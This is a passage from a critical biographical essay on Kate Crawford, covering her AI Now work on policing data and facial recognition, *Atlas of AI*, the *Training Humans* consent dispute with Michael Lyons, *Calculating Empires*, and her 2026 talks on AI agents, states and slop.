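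The study can't show how common the problem is among American police, because Richardson and colleagues deliberately chose places with documented misconduct. They also couldn't inspect most of the software. They could usually establish that suspect records were available, but not that a company had used them or that the records had changed a prediction. To test whether the records changed predictions, researchers would need to run a system with and without them, or compare its predictions with a measure of crime that didn't depend on the police. The effect on the data also depends on the kind of misconduct. In Miami, investigators found excessive use of firearms, and it isn't obvious how this would distort a record of burglaries.

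The paper's claim that systems using such data "cannot escape" the legacy of unlawful policing is therefore stronger than its evidence. Its most practical recommendation, that future legal agreements restrict the later use of records from the period of misconduct, doesn't depend on that claim. None of the agreements examined in the paper included such a restriction.

When Los Angeles police decided in 2019 to scrap some of their data programmes, an article on the AI Now Institute's website mentioned the study. But the department's inspector general had also criticised the programmes, so the study was at most one influence on the decision.

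### Facial recognition

In August 2019, Crawford called in *Nature* for a halt to facial recognition until governments regulated it. Whittaker made a similar demand in congressional testimony published by House Oversight Committee Democrats. She wanted governments and companies to stop using the technology in sensitive social and political settings. She argued that it gives those who use it power over those they identify and that audits and transparency would not fix this, which implies that even a perfectly accurate system could be dangerous.

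Some cities had acted before Crawford's article appeared. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other agencies from using facial recognition, according to The Ploughshares Monitor's *The “plutonium of AI”* (2019). BuzzFeed News reported that Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, had also passed bans by that summer. Crockford noted in *How to regulate face recognition technology* (2022) that a number of American cities and states had rules on government use by 2022.

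The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restricts live facial recognition by police in public places to a few purposes, such as finding missing people. It also bans companies from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. These laws limit only particular uses and do not impose a general halt, and there is no clear evidence that Crawford's article led to any of them.

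### Crawford's departure and the institute today

The date Crawford stopped leading the institute is uncertain. She was one of its two leaders in 2018 and the first author of its 2019 report. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, took on Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West as advisers on AI. The institute describes this as an invitation to its leadership, which suggests that Crawford had stepped down by then. Neither she nor the institute appears to have given a public reason. No evidence suggests that she stepped down because of her Microsoft salary, although the institute now has a rule against corporate donations.

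The institute has operated independently since mid-2022, with foundation funding. Kak and Myers West are its co-executive directors, and Whittaker is its chief adviser. In November 2026, the institute was still issuing statements on bills before Congress.

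## Atlas of AI, the USC and Paris posts, and public recognition

### Paris and Los Angeles

Crawford was still co-directing the AI Now Institute when she took a visiting post in Paris. On 18 September 2019, the École Normale Supérieure (ENS), a leading French university, inaugurated a chair in AI and justice with the Abeona Foundation, which funds research on fairness in AI. ENS (2019) named Crawford the first holder and planned to invite a new expert each year for three years.

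Crawford no longer holds the chair, though biographies disagree on this. The sociologist Karine Gentelet succeeded her for 2020–21, according to ENS's *Karine Gentelet, nouvelle titulaire de la Chaire Abeona* (2020), and the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni has held it more recently, according to Fondation de l'ENS's *Exploring Ethics and AI*. The confusion probably comes from the phrase "inaugural visiting chair", which Crawford's website still used in the present tense in November 2026. Her USC profile goes further and says she "currently holds" the post. She did keep a connection with ENS for a while, co-leading a working group there on the foundations of machine learning, according to an older biography on her website.

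Her main university post is now at the University of Southern California (USC), where the Annenberg School for Communication and Journalism appointed her research professor of communication and STS (science and technology studies) from March 2021. Recent biographies often shorten this to "professor". She is also an honorary professor at the University of Sydney, although ENS's 2019 announcement listed that post at UNSW.

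### One speaker, from mine to waste

*Atlas of AI*, published a month after Crawford joined USC, grew out of a diagram. In *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), Crawford and Vladan Joler, an artist and researcher at the University of Novi Sad in Serbia, set out to show everything needed for an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, to turn on a hall light. The diagram sorts what the device uses into materials, human labour and data.

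Their diagram follows the Echo from left to right, starting with ore in the ground and continuing through smelters, component makers, assembly lines and ships to a customer's home, and then to a waste dump. It also runs from top to bottom, from the person asking a question to the store of human text, images and video that developers use to train AI. The customer pays for the speaker and also supplies Amazon with recordings of her voice. If she repeats a question, Amazon can infer that the first answer failed, so she helps improve the product without pay. In her Twitter research, Crawford had described employees who were not paid for listening to customers, while Echo customers do some of the unpaid work themselves.

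The diagram also compares incomes along the chain. Amnesty International had found cobalt miners, some as young as seven, earning about a dollar a day in dangerous conditions. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, gained an average of $275 million a day in early 2018. Crawford and Joler calculate that a child in a Congolese mine would need more than 700,000 years to earn what Bezos made in one day.

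The comparison is striking, but it is between a wage and the rise in one man's fortune, which was mostly Amazon shares. Crawford and Joler also discuss lithium and cobalt because batteries contain them, but the Echo plugs into the wall and only a separate base has a battery, so those passages are really about phones and electric cars. They say that the exchange with the speaker takes vastly more resources than flicking a switch, but they don't calculate how much of the shared network one request uses.

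Crawford and Joler acknowledge how little of the supply chain anyone can trace. Intel, which had more than 19,000 suppliers, needed over four years to establish that its microprocessors contained no tantalum from the Congo. Outsiders without Intel's access could hardly trace a particular speaker, so Crawford and Joler pieced together a typical route from company documents and other people's investigations. Their account shows what kinds of work and material the industry depends on, but not how much harm a buyer causes by choosing an Echo.

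### The argument of *Atlas of AI*

*Atlas of AI*, which Yale University Press published in April 2021, extends this method to the whole industry. In *Q&A with Microsoft Research's Kate Crawford on Her New Book* (Metter, 2021), Crawford said that people often present AI as abstract and immaterial, and that she wanted to map how it is really made. The first three chapters, on the earth, labour and data, match the three kinds of extraction in the diagram. They describe lithium mines, Amazon warehouses, and people doing small online tasks for low pay so that a system appears automatic. Later chapters cover classification, emotion and the state.

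Crawford's central claim in the book is that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". She argues that it isn't artificial because it consists of natural resources, fuel, labour and infrastructure, and that it isn't intelligent because it can discern nothing without extensive training or rules that people set in advance. In her view, building AI at scale takes so much capital that it ends up serving those who already have power.

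The slogan's claim that AI isn't artificial is partly wordplay, since a car is also made of metal and labour and is still artificial. But it is a good correction to talk of "the cloud", and Crawford was describing AI's demand for energy and minerals before most people had heard of chatbots. The claim that AI isn't intelligent is harder to defend. Children also need years of teaching, so needing training doesn't by itself show that something lacks intelligence.

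Her chapter on emotion has some of the book's best evidence. Companies were selling software that claimed to read people's feelings from their faces, including in job interviews. Crawford traces the idea to the American psychologist Paul Ekman, who went to Papua New Guinea in 1967 to test whether people everywhere recognise the same expressions. He asked members of the Fore people to match photographs of faces to emotions. Critics objected that a short list of possible answers pushes people towards agreement, and that posed expressions may differ from genuine ones. Ekman later helped create a system for coding facial movements, which researchers used to label pictures for training software, making the disputed theory part of the training data.

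Crawford then cites research against the theory. A 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. Another study found that some software rated Black faces as angrier than white ones, even after accounting for how much each person was smiling. Better software wouldn't solve the first problem, because it can't detect a feeling that a face doesn't reveal. But Crawford doesn't properly address the reply that human interviewers misread faces too, and may be more biased. The European Union's AI Act has since banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

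Reviewers mostly welcomed the book. In the *New York Review of Books*, Sue Halpern praised its account of "dehumanizing extractive practices", as quoted on Crawford's page for the book. The most detailed criticism came from a scientist who objected to Crawford's treatment of faces and of Ekman in an earlier project.

### *Training Humans* and the missing consent

That project was *Training Humans*, an exhibition by Crawford and the American artist Trevor Paglen. It ran at the Fondazione Prada's Osservatorio in Milan from September 2019 to February 2020 and displayed pictures of people from computer vision datasets. In the republished version of their accompanying essay, *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen (2021) call training sets the foundation of contemporary machine learning systems.

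ImageNet, a dataset that researchers at Princeton and Stanford released in 2009, labelled people as well as objects. Labels such as "apple" and "orange" are usually harmless, but Crawford and Paglen found a young man drinking beer under "alcoholic" and a smiling woman in a bikini under "slattern". A photograph can't establish either description, and a system trained on these labels learns to apply them to strangers. This is a clear case of the representational harm that Crawford had described to engineers two years earlier. Paglen also made a tool that applied ImageNet's categories to people's own photographs. In *ImageNet Roulette*, he calls the tool a provocation.

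Five days after the exhibition opened, ImageNet's creators published a statement about the problem, and they planned to remove 600,000 pictures, according to The Art Newspaper (2019). The statement didn't mention the art project. The team said it had been studying the dataset's fairness for a year, so Crawford and Paglen probably influenced the publicity, and perhaps the timing, more than the decision to remove the pictures.

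Crawford and Paglen criticised researchers for taking photographs of unsuspecting people from the internet, but they exhibited photographs themselves without asking everyone shown. Michael Lyons, a scientist in Japan, had helped create one of the exhibited datasets, JAFFE, in which ten Japanese women pose facial expressions. The women had agreed to non-commercial scientific use. In *Excavating “Excavating AI”*, Lyons (2020) argues that showing the pictures in Milan broke this agreement, as did a related display at a Prada event at Maxim's restaurant in Paris.

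Visitors and press photographers then spread the faces online. Getty Images was selling a photograph that clearly showed one of the women, by then a professional with a public profile. She was shocked when Lyons told her. He got the picture removed after several days of emails and calls, but he couldn't track down all the other copies.

Crawford addressed the general issue in an interview, saying that she and Paglen had designed the exhibition so that people who recognised their own face, or one they knew, could have it removed. She described this as "a freedom and a sense of agency". The Fondazione Prada wrote to Lyons in August 2020 that the use counted as non-commercial scientific research. Lyons replies that consent has to come first, and that the foundation sold tickets and a catalogue.

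Lyons is right about consent. A woman in Japan can't ask for her picture to come down if she doesn't know it is on a wall in Milan. The argument that the public needs to see datasets to judge them is a reasonable defence for ImageNet, whose creators gathered so many pictures that nobody could contact everyone in them. It doesn't work for ten volunteers whose photographers were easy to reach. Crawford and Paglen could also have blurred the faces.

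His second complaint is about accuracy. The essay says researchers made JAFFE to help machines recognise emotions, and that they believed there were six emotions plus a neutral state. Lyons says he and his colleagues made it in 1996 to study how people perceive expressions, and labelled the expressions as posed. He adds that Ekman proposed six universally recognised expressions and never claimed there were only six emotions. Lyons also says that Crawford said in a Netflix documentary that the research had military origins, and that she hadn't answered his request for evidence. He repeated his account of the dataset in *“Excavating AI” Re-excavated* (2021).

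Lyons had a stake in the dispute, but he knows why he made JAFFE. His corrections weaken the wider argument less, because he acknowledges that many other researchers later used the dataset to train and test software. People can misuse a dataset whatever its creators intended, which is one reason Crawford and her co-authors had proposed that datasheets list unsuitable uses.

### Knowing Machines and *Calculating Empires*

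At USC, Crawford continued her work on training data through Knowing Machines, a research project she leads with Mike Ananny and Jason Schultz, both earlier co-authors of hers. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funds the project. The team includes lawyers, artists and programmers, as well as Luccioni, who later held the Paris chair.

Its members study how people make datasets as well as what the datasets contain. For one study, they interviewed 18 dataset creators about the compromises involved in their work. For another, *Models All the Way Down*, they examined LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion captioned images that developers used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. No person could check that many pairs, so LAION-5B's creators took images and captions from the web, had an existing AI model score how well they matched, and kept the pairs above a cut-off. Any blind spots in that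 model could therefore affect which pictures later models learned from. The team examined this selection process step by step, so its evidence is more direct than the Echo diagram's.

Crawford returned to very large diagrams with *Calculating Empires*, a mural 24 metres long that she and Joler spent four years making. It charts technology and power since 1500, from the printing press to deepfakes, and includes the quipu, the knotted cords Andean peoples used to keep records. The work premiered at the Fondazione Prada in 2023 and won a Silver Lion at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale. Crawford's relationship with the foundation outlasted the dispute over *Training Humans*, and she sits on its steering committee.

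Crawford says the work taught her that history is also about who has the power to set the rules (Ahmed, 2026, *AI is capable of remarkable feats. And has the power to kill*). A mural is a good way to make people notice that a new technology has precursors, but it is less suited to showing causes. Placing a colonial census near a modern database suggests a connection, though a historian would still have to show that one influenced the other, and what changed in between.

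### Honours since 2019

Most of her recent awards are for the diagrams and the book. TIME also included her in its 2023 list of influential people in AI. Knowing Machines quotes the European Commission's jury, which said *Calculating Empires* "challenges us to redefine our relationship with current socio-technical structures".

| Year | Awarding body and honour | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Design Museum, London: Beazley Design of the Year | *Anatomy of an AI System*, with Joler |
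| By 2021 | British Society for the History of Science: Ayrton Prize | *Excavating AI*, with Paglen |
| 2021 or later | Society for the History of Technology: Sally Hacker Prize | *Atlas of AI* |
| 2021 or later | Association for Information Science and Technology: best book award | *Atlas of AI* |
| 2023 | TIME: TIME100 AI | Her influence in AI |
| 2024 | European Commission: Grand Prize for art and technology | *Calculating Empires*, with Joler |
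| 2024 | Boghossian Foundation: Boghossian Art Prize | *Calculating Empires*, with Joler |
| 2025 | Venice Architecture Biennale: Silver Lion | *Calculating Empires*, with Joler |

Her fellowships include one in Berlin from May to August 2023, according to the Robert Bosch Academy. She also serves on the AI council that advises Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez.

### Agents, states and slop

In a Paris talk in April 2025, Crawford discussed generative AI as both a cultural change and a material force, according to Beaux-Arts de Paris (2025). By March 2026, when she spoke at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, her main subject was AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. If a company's agent pays a fraudster, the firm that designed the agent, the firm that installed it, the company and the employee who used it can all blame one another. Crawford calls this a "shell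 game" and wants "accountability forensics", meaning systems that trace where each decision was made. In 2013, she and Schultz had similarly proposed that companies keep records of their predictions.

Such records would help investigators, but even if a log showed that the agent had misread an invoice, lawmakers or courts would still have to decide whether its designer or its user bears the loss. Crawford expects regulators to demand a clear chain of responsibility. She also warned that agents able to read unsent drafts and deleted pictures would upend privacy, and asked what limits should apply to agents in war.

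Her August 2026 lecture in Berlin discussed the role of states. The abstract in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Mapping Empires* (2026) describes governments as now treating the most advanced models as strategic assets and instruments of statecraft, and places this within an older history of empire. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supports the claim about governments. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The comparison with empire fits this dispute less well, since a government was pressuring a powerful company in its own country.

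Two days later, Crawford spoke about "slop", the mass of low-quality AI-generated text, pictures and video. C/O Berlin's *The Metabolic Logic of AI Slop* (2026) summarises her view that slop is the cultural result of an industry that turns minerals, labour and human knowledge into endless output. Developers then train new models on some of that output, which she expects to make the damage worse.

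There is evidence for that last concern. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lost rarer kinds of content and eventually deteriorated. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that models could avoid this if developers kept the human data and added synthetic data to it. So more slop won't necessarily make models worse, though it can still make the internet worse for people.

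### "Statistical probability at scale"

In Barcelona, Crawford also said that it was a mistake to compare agents with human intelligence, because agents have "statistical probability at scale" instead. She would rather ask what agents are doing, how people can track it and how it will change their lives. She objects to the comparison partly because people have historically used the word "intelligence" to rank populations by their supposed worth.

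A result from that summer tests how much her description explains. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys. The model took 60 hours, and its usage cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

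Crawford could accept all of this and keep her view. The model had learned from mathematics that people wrote, it ran on expensive hardware, and a researcher worked with it. An impressive answer doesn't prove that the model reached it as a person would. She might also ask who would be responsible if someone exploited such a flaw after an agent found it in a system already in use.

Someone who thinks the model is intelligent would reply that it can't have copied the attack, because the experts who reviewed HAWK hadn't found one. "Statistical probability" may describe how a model chooses its next word, but that description is little help in judging what problems the model can solve, just as a description of neurons is little help in judging whether someone can do algebra.

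This example is consistent with Crawford's claim that agents work very differently from people. Her claim in *Atlas of AI* that AI isn't intelligent holds only if intelligence means more than solving hard, unfamiliar problems. Someone who hears "statistics" and expects a system to repeat what it has read will underestimate both its uses and its dangers. The example also weakens her 2016 argument that superintelligence is a distraction.

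### The next book

*The Time of AI*, a listing by the literary agency Agence Eliane Benisti, announced Crawford's next book for 2026 with the American publisher Farrar, Straus & Giroux. The listing describes five parts, on words, images, sounds, motion and systems. Each part is about how AI is changing something people make and the industries that depend on it.

The book was probably still unpublished in late November 2026. The Weizenbaum Institute said on 30 July that Crawford would work on her new book during her month in Berlin, but didn't give its title. In November, her website still listed *Atlas of AI* as her latest book. Publication in 2026 looks unlikely, and the title and plan may change.
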